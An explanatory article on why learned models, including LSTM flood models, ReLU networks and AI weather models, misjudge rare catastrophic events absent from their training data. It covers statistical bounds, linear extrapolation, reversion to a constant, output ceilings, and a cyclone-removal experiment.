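# How learned models extrapolate to rare catastrophic events that are sparse or absent in their training data

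## What a training record can and cannot say about rare catastrophes

A learned model is a computer program that takes its rules from data. A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match many past cases. Hydrologists use such models to forecast floods, meteorologists use them to forecast the weather, and the language models behind chatbots are trained by the same kind of procedure. Sooner or later, each of these models receives an input from conditions that its training data barely cover or do not cover at all, and it still returns an answer. Catastrophes are the most serious case because past data contain few of these rare events.

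Suppose a flood model for a single river is trained on 40 years of rainfall and river flow. The data a model learns from are its training record, and this record contains no 200-year flood. A 200-year flood is one of a size that the river reaches or exceeds once every 200 years on average, so its return period is 200 years. The US Geological Survey's primer *100 year flood* puts the chance of such a flood at 0.5% in any one year. Forty years is a realistic length for a record. For example, the Swiss river data used in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks* (Baste, Klotz and colleagues, 2025) run from 1981 to 2020.

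A 200-year flood has a 0.5% chance of occurring in any given year. If the years are independent, the chance that a river goes 40 years without one is 0.995⁴⁰, or about 82%. Most rivers with this risk would therefore have no such flood in 40 years of data. The record would have to run for about 600 years to have a 95% chance of including at least one. The same calculation gives a house in the 100-year floodplain a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage, as USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* explains.

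### What 40 years without the flood rule out

The quiet years do carry some information. Let p be the unknown chance of the flood in a year. A run of n years without one then has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p makes a long run implausible, and the usual convention is to reject any p that gives the run a probability below 5%. The largest p that survives solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With n = 40, the rule gives 7.5% a year and the exact solution gives 7.2%, or one flood every 14 years. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) gives the general form, −ln(α)/n, where α is the tolerated chance of error. For α = 1%, the bound is about 4.6/n.

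The rule comes from medicine, where each patient counts as a trial. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes a hospital that has too few monitored beds, so it puts low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks in ordinary ones. After 100 patients, none has had a cardiac arrest, but the upper bound on the risk is still 3%, which is too high to be reassuring.

For catastrophes the bound is too loose to be much use. In the flood example it is 14 times the true rate, and doubling the length of the record only halves it. Lowering it to 0.5% would take 600 years without the flood, and lowering it to one in 10,000 would take 30,000. The interval also extends down to zero, so the same 40-year record is consistent with a river that produces this flood every 14 years and with one that never will. An engineer deciding how high to build a dam needs information from outside the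 record to tell those two rivers apart, such as an expert's prior judgement of the rate.

The bound also covers only one kind of event, chosen in advance. A bound that covers many kinds at once has to be larger. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* uses the example of a New Zealand health report that distinguished 75 types of cancer. Splitting the 5% allowance evenly over 75 kinds of event raises the bound from 3/n to about 7.3/n.

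### Why training on average error neglects rare events

Now suppose that the record does contain the flood, once. Most learned models come from a procedure that statisticians call empirical risk minimization, which Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) set out in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*. The modeler picks a loss function ℓ, which measures how bad the prediction f(x) is when the true outcome was y. The squared difference is a common choice. Training then searches for the model f with the smallest average loss over the n cases in the record:

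average loss = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

Each of the n training cases has weight 1/n in the average loss, so an event that makes up a millionth of the data has a millionth of the weight. If the model's error on that event is 100 times its typical error, the squared error is 10,000 times the typical loss and adds 1% to the average. Removing that error completely would lower the average about as much as cutting the error on every ordinary day by half a percent. A flexible model can sometimes do both, but where the two conflict, training improves the fit to ordinary days at the expense of the rare event.

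Training makes the neglect worse because each step uses only a small random batch of cases. With batches of 256, the size that Baste and colleagues used, a one-in-a-million case turns up in roughly one step out of 3,900. *Highly Imbalanced Regression with Tabular Data in SEP and Other Applications* (2025) proposes putting rare cases in every batch for data such as solar radiation storms, where the imbalance exceeds 1,000 to 1 and some random batches contain no rare cases. Another method is to give rare cases more weight in the loss. In the regional weather model of *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026), more than 90% of the training samples are low-intensity, and the developers multiply the loss on intense rain by up to three. Neither method helps if the training data contain no examples of the rare event.

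Scores computed after training usually average over cases as well, so they can hide failure on rare events. *PARIS* (2025) compares methods for predicting the strength of geomagnetic storms. A rival method had a slightly lower average error, but PARIS did much better on the most severe storms.

Baste and colleagues trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of neural network for sequences, on 196 Swiss catchments and tested it on later years. Its median score was 0.84, on a scale where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow. A hybrid model, which combines a network with conventional hydrological equations, scored 0.79. Choosing by median score would therefore favor the LSTM, yet it could not output more than 73 mm of runoff a day, however heavy the rainfall, even though its training record included a flood of 183 mm.

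Chang and Sapsis (2025), in *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning*, join the two problems, the missing event and the misleading average, in one theorem. Let E be the set of extreme inputs, with total probability at most δ. A record of n independent cases misses E entirely with probability at least p whenever

n ≤ log p / log(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.005 and p = 0.82, this gives n of about 40, as in the flood calculation. The theorem then gives a lower bound on the Wasserstein distance between the true distribution of outcomes and the distribution the model implies. This is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, and it is at least the difference between their means. If the model's net error on ordinary inputs is at most a fraction C of its net error on E, with C below 1, ordinary inputs can cancel at most that fraction, so the distance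 is at least (1 − C) times the net error on E.

The theorem assumes, without proving, that the model does worse where data are missing. Under that assumption, good performance on ordinary inputs cannot correct the predicted distribution.

### Three definitions of an out-of-distribution input

An out-of-distribution input differs from those in the training record, and it can differ in at least three ways. Suppose the record for a river describes each day by its rainfall and soil wetness. It contains dry days on dry soil, days with 100 mm of rain on dry soil, and days with drizzle on soaked soil.

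A day with 150 mm of rain is outside the recorded range of a single variable, rainfall. This kind of extrapolation is the easiest to detect, because it only requires comparing each variable with its recorded minimum and maximum.

A day with 90 mm of rain on soaked soil passes a check that looks at each variable separately, because the record contains rain that heavy and soil that wet. But the record has no day with both, and the combination causes the flood because soaked soil cannot absorb the rain. *Here be dragons* (Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber, 2014) introduced a tool to detect such combinations in ecology, where researchers project the ranges of species into new conditions and where most checks looked at one variable at a time. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "out-of-combination" for inputs like this, which combine familiar values in a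 new way.

The third definition uses the convex hull of the data, which on a scatter plot is the shape of a rubber band stretched around all the points. The 90 mm storm on soaked soil falls outside the band. A day with 50 mm on half-wet soil falls inside it, even though the record has no such day either, so the hull and the combination check can give different results.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use the hull definition, which counts a new point as interpolation if it falls inside the hull and extrapolation if it falls outside. They show that this definition stops being useful when inputs have many variables. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to land inside the hull only if the record has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points, which is over ten trillion at d = 100. Nearly every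 new photograph or weather map is then an extrapolation, including the great majority that models handle well, so the label no longer predicts failure.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that most test inputs do fall inside the hull of the training data when measured in the last internal layer of typical networks. Even there, closeness to the training data tracked accuracy better than hull membership did, so the hull is a poor warning sign on either account. Baste and colleagues grant that extrapolation is hard to define in high dimensions, so they build test storms whose rainfall lies at or beyond the edge of the observed range. For catastrophes, the useful definition of extrapolation is prediction beyond the range of the record, especially in the variables that drive the damage.

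### Few examples, examples elsewhere, or none

How much a training record helps depends on how close its nearest examples are to the event being predicted, and when examples are few, each one matters a great deal. *Accelerating HEC-RAS* (2025) reports a test on a stretch of the Mississippi below Vicksburg, with the historic flood of 2011 held back from training. A model trained on part of the data from 2002 and 2008 failed badly on that flood. A second model, trained on all the data from those two years, including a 50-year flood in 2008, followed the rise and fall of the 2011 flood reasonably well. This is one flood on one stretch of river, but it shows that the routine practice of setting data aside to check a model can be risky, because that data may include the only big flood in the record.

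In other cases the local record has no example but records from other places do. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's global flood model, which draws on 152,259 years of data from 5,680 watersheds. A 200-year flood has a 0.5% chance of occurring on a given river each year, so those data should contain about 760 of them, though not all independent, because neighboring rivers often flood in the same storm. The model outperformed a leading global forecasting system on rivers whose data it had never used, but the published comparison stops at 10-year floods. *HydroTuring* (2026) gives some reason for caution about larger ones. It tested released weights from the same line of models on storms of up to ten times the largest on record, and only 7% of the added rain came out as runoff, though the test used mock values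 for several inputs.

Some extreme events are physically possible but so rare that the short observational record contains no example of them. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, call these events gray swans. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues simulated this situation by removing every strong tropical cyclone from the training data of an AI weather model, which then failed to forecast the strongest ones. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model still forecast strong storms there, though less well than with the full data.

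### A rare draw or a changed world

An unprecedented flood can happen for two reasons. One is that conditions are unchanged and an event with a 0.5% chance has finally occurred. Engelke and colleagues concentrate on this case, in which the extreme input comes from the same distribution as the training data and is bound to occur eventually. The other is that conditions have changed. USGS warns that the size of a 100-year flood may change over time, because dams, paved ground and shifts in climate alter how often a river reaches a given flow.

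If changes upstream turn the 200-year flood into a 50-year flood, the chance of at least one in the next 40 years rises from 18% to 55%, but the old record stays the same. The rule of three also fails, because it assumes that p is the same every year. A longer record helps if a short one is unrepresentative by chance, but if the river has changed, it may only add more years from before the change. Changes don't always affect the largest floods most. According to USGS, paving over fields generally increases small floods much more than large ones, because in a large flood the soil is already saturated and the rain would run off anyway.

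### Why any guarantee needs an added assumption

In all these cases, no training method can determine from the record alone how a system will respond to events beyond it. Two rivers could respond identically to every storm in the record but differently to a larger one, with one rising by 2 meters and the other by 6. Any training procedure that uses only the record must return the same forecast for both rivers, so it will be wrong by at least 2 meters for one of them. If the second river rose by 20 meters instead, that minimum error would be 9 meters, and the record places no upper limit on it. Engelke and colleagues make the general point that regions without data provide no information, so any statistical guarantee there requires additional assumptions.

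An assumption helps by ruling out one of the rivers. If the modeler knows that the response is a straight line, two exact points determine it everywhere. Conservation of water rules out a river where a huge storm on soaked soil produces almost no runoff. Less obvious assumptions can also be enough. In *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026) predict the effect of drug combinations from data on single drugs, and prove that this is possible if the interaction has a particular mathematical form and random variation pushes the outcome in a consistent direction. The neural-network version that one would run does not enforce all of those conditions, so the proof does not automatically apply to it.

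Flood hydrology has always relied on an assumption about floods larger than those on record. Forty years of data are too few to measure a river's 200-year flood directly, so hydrologists fit a probability curve to the yearly peaks and extend it to estimate the flood's size. Even for the more frequent 100-year flood, the estimate can be imprecise. For the Big Piney River in Missouri, USGS gives a 90% range of 36,600 to 56,400 cubic feet per second, and such a range is only as reliable as the curve used to calculate it.

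## What a model predicts outside the range of its training data

A hydrologist who extends a flood curve past the largest recorded flood chooses the shape of the extension. A neural network's predictions also have a definite shape beyond its training data, but the network's components and how training adjusts them determine that shape, and the modeler may never have considered it.

Neural networks consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant called a bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. Training changes the weights and biases but not the activation function. The common activation functions differ most in how they treat large sums. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its output can grow without limit. The sigmoid levels off at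 0 and 1, and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) levels off at −1 and 1.

A network's predictions outside the range of its training data can depend heavily on its activation function. Kumar (2025), in *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering*, trained three networks on the same 20 simulated measurements of a building sinking into the ground over two years. The true settlement after t years was 100 · (1 − e^(−t/2)) mm, which reaches 63 mm after two years and levels off near 100 mm. The networks differed only in their activation function, and all three fitted the data with typical errors of 2 to 3 mm, so the data gave no basis for choosing among them. For year ten, when the true settlement was 99 mm, the ReLU network predicted about 290 mm, while the tanh and sigmoid networks predicted about 60 mm.

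### Straight-line extrapolation

The prediction of 290 mm comes from extending a straight line. In a simple ReLU network, each unit adds a kink where the sum it computes crosses zero, so the network's output is a chain of straight pieces. Training places the kinks where the data bend. Past the last kink, the output follows a single straight line indefinitely.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a more precise result. Start at the point where all inputs are zero and move outward in any direction v. After a distance t, take a further step of length h. The change in the network's output f then approaches a fixed multiple of h:

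f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β · h as t grows.

The slope β depends on the training data and the direction. The difference between β and the slope at distance t shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t.

The proof assumes an idealized network with two layers, infinitely many units, random starting weights of a certain scale, and training on squared error in infinitely small steps. These conditions, called the neural tangent kernel regime, make training equivalent to kernel regression, a statistical method with an exact formula. No real network meets them, so Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary ReLU networks with many depths, widths and training settings. Straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the training data always explained more than 99% of their variation, and the predictions became straight almost as soon as the data ended.

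Suppose storm damage grows with the cube of wind speed and the training record stops at 50 m/s. If damage at 50 m/s is 1, the true damage at 80 m/s is (80/50)³, or 4.1. A model that extrapolates in a straight line from 50 m/s, with the correct slope at that point, predicts 1 + 3 · (80 − 50)/50, or 2.8, which is about a third too low. At 60 m/s the true damage is 1.73 and the model predicts 1.6, so a test on storms slightly stronger than the record would find only a small error. At 100 m/s the true damage is 8 and the model predicts 4.

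Even this calculation favors the network, because it assumes that the network has the right slope at the edge of its training data, where a record of extremes has the fewest cases. In Kumar's experiment, a line with the true slope at year two would have reached about 210 mm by year ten. The network's last linear segment was steeper and reached 290 mm.

Straight-line extrapolation is correct when the true response is a straight line, but the training data must also cover enough directions. When Xu and colleagues restricted some input variables to positive values, or held one constant, the errors on a straight-line target became much larger. They connect this to missing combinations of features, as when a photo collection shows camels only in deserts. A river record with no heavy rain on soaked soil has the same kind of gap.

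Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exactness at Inference* that the data must also include every kink in the true response. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with 50 teeth exactly, but if its training data contain only three teeth, it will not produce the other 47. This condition matters for catastrophes that begin at a threshold. For example, a levee keeps flood damage at zero until the water rises over the top. If the record contains no such flood, the straight line through the recorded damage stays at zero however high the river gets.

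### Other activation functions and normalization

Changing a network's activation function changes the curve it predicts outside the training data, but doesn't make that curve correct in general. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolated well when the activation function resembled the function they had to learn. Tanh networks extrapolated a tanh curve correctly if the training data covered a wide enough range, but they failed on other curves. Networks with a squaring activation extrapolated a quadratic curve correctly with two layers but not with four, because each extra layer raises the degree of the polynomial the network computes.

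Many current language models use smoother relatives of ReLU, such as the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU). A single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens towards zero on the other. Rocha and colleagues tested whether GELU networks also flatten on one side by training networks on y = x² for x between −3 and 3. Outside that range, 14 of 15 GELU networks grew on both sides, because fitting both arms of the curve normally takes units that face in opposite directions. Far from the data the growth was linear, and at x = 200 one network predicted about 1,100 instead of the true value of 40,000.

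Near the data, however, between 3 and 6, the GELU network followed the true curve more closely than the ReLU and sigmoid networks did. The sigmoid network leveled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the largest value in its training data was 9. A network whose units level off can therefore still predict values beyond those in its training data, up to a plateau that depends on its weights.

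The idealized theory also has an exception to straight-line extrapolation. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied the reverse arrangement, with training data extremely far from zero and a test input near zero. The same kind of ReLU network then extrapolates along a quadratic curve. The result depends on where zero lies, which is partly the modeler's choice. Modelers usually rescale inputs so that ordinary values are near zero and extreme values are far from it. Most extremes therefore fall in the straight-line case.

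Layer normalization, a common operation in modern networks, makes a larger difference. It shifts and rescales the signals within a layer to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, so doubling a very large input hardly changes the signals that leave the layer. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single layer normalization anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps its average output, taken over random starting weights, below a finite limit for any training data and any input. Without layer normalization, some training data make that average grow without limit. They proved that the finite limit exists for almost all popular activation functions, including GELU.

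In tests on ordinary networks, the predictions of ReLU networks without normalization continued the trend at the edge of the training data, while the predictions of those with normalization soon leveled off. In another test, networks trained on small proteins predicted a structural property of larger ones. Networks with layer normalization explained 50% of the variation in that property among the larger proteins, compared with 31% for networks without it, although the two kinds had performed almost equally on small proteins.

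Limiting a model's output prevents extremely large predictions, but Ziomek and colleagues note that a prediction within the limit can still be wrong. In the wind example, if a network leveled off at 1, its value at the edge of the training data, its prediction at 80 m/s would be further from the true value of 4.1 than the straight line's.

### Reversion to the best constant guess

The examples so far had one input or a handful. A photograph or a page of text has thousands, and networks for such inputs often behave differently. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions tend to drift towards a single constant. That constant is close to the best guess one could make without looking at the input at all, which they call the optimal constant solution:

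c* = the value of c that minimizes (1/n) · [ℓ(c, y₁) + … + ℓ(c, yₙ)].

Here ℓ is again the loss function, and y₁ to yₙ are the recorded outcomes. For squared error, c* is the average outcome. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss, c* is the share of each class in the training data.

They tested this on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews, with three loss functions and two families of network. The unfamiliar inputs included blurred faces, sketches of objects the networks had learned from photographs, skin images from patients in other countries, and reviews by new users. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a separate classifier to distinguish it from the training data. Predictions were closer to the optimal constant solution on test sets that the classifier could more easily distinguish. The outputs were not just shrinking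 in general, because networks that also predicted their own margin of error gave wider margins on less familiar inputs, as the optimal constant solution would.

Training aligns each layer's weights with the few patterns of signals that the training inputs produce. An unfamiliar input produces signals that partly miss those patterns, so each layer passes on less of the signal than usual, and the reduction compounds. If each of ten layers passed on 80% of the usual signal, only 11% would be left at the end. The biases, which are the same for every input, then determine most of the output. Kang and colleagues computed the final layers' output for a signal of zero and found that it was close to the optimal constant solution. Their proof covers only simplified networks with two classes. In those networks, the final bias depends on the training cases closest to the boundary between the classes,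 so it matches the optimal constant solution only if those cases have the same mix of classes as the rest.

For rare catastrophes, the best constant guess is almost always "no catastrophe". If a disaster occurs in 0.5% of the training cases, a classifier that reverts completely gives it a probability of 0.5%, even when the input describes the conditions that cause it. For a quantity such as river flow, the constant is the average. A record of 10,000 days at 2 mm of runoff and one day at 183 mm has an average of 2.02 mm, so the flood barely changes it. Kumar gives an example from earthquake engineering, where shaking can make wet soil behave like a liquid, which is called liquefaction. In a database with 200 cases of liquefaction and 4,800 without it, always predicting "no liquefaction" is right 96% of the time but misses all 200 cases. Rocha and colleagues suggest that reversion may be more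 dangerous than runaway growth, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling number than an absurd one.

A different loss function can make a network default to a cautious output on unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each action, with 1 point for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess scores 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · (−4) = −3.5 points on average, so the best constant policy is to decline. On four datasets, these networks declined more often as the inputs differed more from the training data. Standard classifiers almost never declined, because declining was never the correct label in their training data.

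One could design a flood warning in the same way. Suppose the chance of a flood is 0.5%, a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a missed flood has a loss of K. If the system ignores its input, the average loss is 0.005 · K for never warning and 0.995 for always warning, so always warning is the best constant action once K exceeds 199. This protects people only if the network reverts to that action when a dangerous input arrives, and it may not.

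Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. Images of digits altered to fool a classifier moved its predictions away from the constant. Speckled noise on photographs of faces did the same to a network that estimated age. In both cases the internal signals grew. A possible reason in the second case is that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles, since it predicted higher ages as the noise increased.

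The face example is relevant to catastrophes because an extreme event is often a stronger version of something familiar. A record storm contains more of what a flood model uses to predict high flows, so it may strengthen the model's internal signals instead of weakening them. The eight datasets are not enough to tell whether this happens, because most of their test inputs were unusual in style or quality but had ordinary outcomes. The study's distance measure is also informative only if outcomes are distributed similarly in training and testing, and a catastrophe changes the outcomes as well as the inputs.

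### The ceiling in LSTM flood models

Some networks have a highest possible output that no input can exceed. The LSTM, the standard learned model for river flow, is one of them when it ends in a linear output layer. It processes the weather day by day and keeps a memory value c for each of its hidden units. An input gate sets how much of the day's information enters the memory, and a forget gate sets how much of the old memory remains. An output gate o, which lies between 0 and 1, then gives the unit's hidden value:

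h = o · tanh(c).

Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, so does h, however large the memory becomes. The output layer multiplies each hidden value by a weight w and adds a bias b. Since no product w · h can exceed the absolute value of w, the predicted flow must satisfy

flow = b + w₁h₁ + … + wₖhₖ ≤ b + |w₁| + … + |wₖ|.

The ceiling on the river flow that an LSTM can predict is fixed once training ends. Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, explain that more varied training data raise this ceiling, because the weights must grow to fit higher flows. They compared one LSTM trained on 531 US river basins with 531 LSTMs trained on one basin each. In a separate test period, only 10 observed flows exceeded the shared model's ceiling, while more than 6,000 exceeded the ceilings of the single-basin models. Yet they surveyed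 150 studies published from 2021 to 2023 and found that 122 had trained on individual basins.

Even a shared model can have a prediction ceiling well below the largest values in its training data. The Swiss LSTM of Baste and colleagues had a ceiling of 73 mm, although 66 days in its training data, about 0.01% of the total, exceeded that value. The researchers could not determine why the ceiling was so low. Possible causes include squared-error training on rare events, noisy measurements, and a change in how water reaches the river during large floods.

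To study how the LSTM responds to larger storms, researchers took 201 days of heavy rain in 25 catchments and replaced the rainfall with statistical estimates of storms with return periods of 50, 100 and 300 years. The LSTM's output never reached its ceiling. Its highest output was 60 mm, for a storm that dropped 304 mm in a day. Even 1,000 mm of rain a day for five days, a total greater than Switzerland's highest recorded annual rainfall, did not raise the output above 60 mm.

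The LSTM's response flattened well before that point. In the three catchments with the strongest runoff, rainfall rose by 39% between the 50-year and 300-year storms, but the predicted peak flow rose by only 6%. Across the largest events in all 25 catchments, rainfall rose by 43% and the predicted peak by 25%. In real catchments, peak flow tends to rise by a larger percentage than rainfall, because more of the ground becomes saturated and a larger share of each extra millimeter runs off.

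Baste and colleagues tested whether the explanation was that the memory values had become so large that tanh had levelled off. They counted the hidden units whose tanh value was at least 0.9 in size and found that the memory was not full. In Magliaso-Ponte, one of the strongest-responding catchments, at most 48 of the 64 units reached this threshold, and the number was the same for the 50-year, 100-year and 300-year one-day storms. In Andermatt, another of these catchments, the number fell from 37 to 34 as the storms grew. In most of the one-day storms, the input gate kept the extra rain out of the memory or the forget gate discarded most of what the memory already held. Three-day storms filled more of the units because the memory had time to build up.

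Larger networks and more data raised the limits, but the highest output was still far below the largest flow in the training data.

| Training data and network size | Ceiling from the formula | Highest output in tests | Largest flow in training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Swiss rivers, 64 hidden units | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| Swiss rivers, 256 hidden units | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| Swiss and US rivers, 256 hidden units | 194 | 110 | 299 |

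These experiments changed only the rainfall and kept the original day's temperature and sunshine, so some combinations of inputs may have been unrealistic. The storm estimates were also for single weather stations, whereas the training data were averages over whole catchments. Both problems could affect the exact amount of flattening, but neither affects the formula for the ceiling, which holds for every input. A hybrid flood model given the same altered rainfall responded almost in proportion to it, so the altered inputs alone do not explain the LSTM's behavior.

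Replacing the sigmoid and tanh functions inside an LSTM with functions that do not level off could remove the ceiling on its predictions, but its memory could grow without limit and make training unstable. A newer variant uses an exponential input gate, but Baste and colleagues say the extra steps needed to stabilize it bring back a form of saturation.

### Which continuation to expect

The evidence for straight-line growth and for reversion to a constant comes from different networks, so the two findings need not conflict. According to Rocha and colleagues, straight-line growth is typical of networks that predict an unbounded quantity from a few inputs without normalization. Reversion is typical of networks with many inputs. A classifier's probabilities cannot exceed 1, but straight-line growth in the scores used to compute them can produce high confidence far from the training data.

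Ziomek and colleagues offer a geometric reason why some networks' outputs grow without limit while others revert to a constant. Their proof of unlimited growth assumes that training inputs point in broadly similar directions from zero. This rarely holds with thousands of input variables, because most pairs of inputs are then almost at right angles. An idealized ReLU network with that many inputs also gives nearly constant output until the inputs become very large. The same network's output could therefore stay nearly constant for moderately unusual inputs and grow linearly for far more extreme ones. Kang and colleagues found the same shrinking signals in networks with and without normalization, so normalization cannot fully explain why outputs revert to a constant.

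The LSTM ceiling is compatible with both results. The straight-line theorem does not cover LSTMs, whose internal functions level off, and the ceiling limits the output without determining its value below that limit. AI weather models also appear to cap the strength of the storms they predict, but the evidence for this comes from their forecasts, not from the formula for the LSTM ceiling.

In the wind example, all these continuations are too low at 80 m/s because the damage curve bends upward. The true damage is 4.1, while a straight line gives 2.8 and a network that levels off at the edge of its data gives 1. The best constant guess, the average damage in the record, is even lower. Where the true curve levels off, as in the settlement experiment, a straight line is too high.

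Flood models may need to extrapolate even when no single input is extreme. *HydroTuring* illustrates this with six variables, each divided into ten ranges, which makes a million combinations. Forty years of daily data contain 14,610 days, so they can cover at most 1.5% of these combinations. Many of the missing combinations may never occur, but a flood model has no training data for any that do.

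A modeler can test how a model extrapolates before a catastrophe occurs by raising one input in steps and plotting the output, as Baste and colleagues did with rainfall. The plot shows where the output levels off or rises too steeply, but it doesn't show what the correct output would be. To recognize that a limit of 60 mm was too low, they needed the 183 mm flood in the record and the knowledge that soaked ground sheds a larger share of the rain.

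## How AI weather models forecast events stronger than any in their training data

Researchers test whether AI weather models have a ceiling like the LSTM's by checking their forecasts of storms, rain and heat more extreme than any in their training data.

An AI weather model takes the state of the global atmosphere at one moment, x(t), and predicts the state a short time later:

x(t + Δt) = M(x(t), θ).

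M is a neural network with weights θ, and the time step Δt is often six hours. Each prediction becomes the network's next input, so a five-day forecast takes 20 six-hour steps. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reanalysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physics-based model, which computes the weather from equations for physical processes.

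*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 studies that compare AI models with physics-based ones. AI models now match or beat physics-based models on most average scores, and they usually do better on extreme temperatures and the paths of tropical cyclones. Only a few of the studies cover record-breaking events, and in those the physics-based models generally still performed better.

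### Training without the strongest storms

The cleanest way to test extrapolation is to remove the strong events from the training data and retrain the model. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* with FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that takes much less compute to train than its successors.

The researchers measured a tropical cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its center, which is lower in stronger storms. For every snapshot of the atmosphere from 1979 to 2015, they found the lowest sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics. It was below about 989 hectopascals (hPa) in a quarter of the snapshots and below about 970 hPa in 5% of them. They removed snapshots in which it was below 988 hPa, close to the median pressure of a Category 3 storm in ERA5 (987 hPa). Because part of the training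 links each snapshot to the next two, they also removed the two snapshots before each strong storm. In total, they removed 25% of the data.

The test used storms from 2018 to 2023 that stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, which the paper calls Category 5. The label is approximate, since more than 20 storms reached Category 5 by wind speed in those years but only 20 met this definition in ERA5.

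| Training set | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | All snapshots with tropical pressure below 988 hPa |
| Random deletions | Equally many snapshots, none with a Category 3 to 5 storm |
| No strong western Pacific cyclones | Snapshots below 988 hPa in that basin |
| No strong North Atlantic cyclones | Snapshots below 988 hPa in that basin |

The set with random deletions is a control. If models trained on it do well, a shortage of data can't explain why the models trained without strong cyclones do badly. The researchers trained five models on each set, 25 in all, starting from different random weights. Training each model took about a week on four high-end graphics processors.

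The main example is Hurricane Lee, a Category 5 storm of 2023 whose winds strengthened by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Each model made forecasts from 51 slightly different starting states, which gave 255 forecasts of the storm for each training set. When the models were trained on the full data or on data with random deletions, almost all the forecasts took Lee below 970 hPa, though about a day late. When strong cyclones were removed from the training data, every forecast had Lee weaken at first and then recover slowly, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days.

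The other storms followed the same pattern. When the forecast began a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, the models trained without strong cyclones followed its growth for about a day. Then the predicted strengthening slowed sharply, and the typical forecast barely went below 980 hPa. When the forecast began a day after the storm had passed 988 hPa, the storm in the input was already stronger than any tropical cyclone in the training data, and the models predicted that it would weaken. A few runs reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

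These forecasts are false negatives because they predict a moderate Category 3 storm when a devastating one is coming, and nothing in the output marks them as unreliable. Routine checks would not have caught the problem either, because the models trained without strong cyclones did as well as the others on global weather, storm tracks, and Category 1 and 2 storms. Models trained with a quarter of the data removed at random performed about as well as those trained on all of it, so the smaller amount of data was not the cause.

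Messori and colleagues describe a simpler demonstration from 2019, in which a neural network was trained to reproduce the Lorenz system, a small set of equations with chaotic behavior. The network did so almost perfectly when its training data covered the whole system, but did very poorly on any part the researchers had left out.

### Which storms count as similar

The training set without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms below 988 hPa, because storms outside the tropics often reach such pressures, but these did not help the model forecast strong tropical cyclones. Extratropical cyclones draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat that water vapor releases as it condenses, and have their strongest winds near the center. In the tropics, winds get clearly stronger as pressure falls, whereas at higher latitudes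 very low pressure often comes with light winds. The training data therefore covered pressures of 970 hPa, but not in combination with the wind pattern of a tropical cyclone.

Training on strong tropical cyclones from one ocean helped the models forecast strong cyclones in another. Models trained without strong storms from one basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic, forecast that every test storm in that basin would intensify, and they predicted pressures well below 970 hPa for many of them. On 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as models trained on the full data. This transfer between oceans surprised Sun and colleagues because the inputs indirectly indicate location, so a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

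Excluding western Pacific storms is a harder test than excluding North Atlantic ones because it removes about half of the strong examples from the training data. Western Pacific storms accounted for about 51% of the removals in the global experiment, compared with only about 9% for North Atlantic storms.

The researchers also tested whether the forecast storms obeyed a basic physical law. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the pressure force towards the center of a tropical cyclone approximately balances the effects of the curved path and of the Earth's rotation:

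g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f · V.

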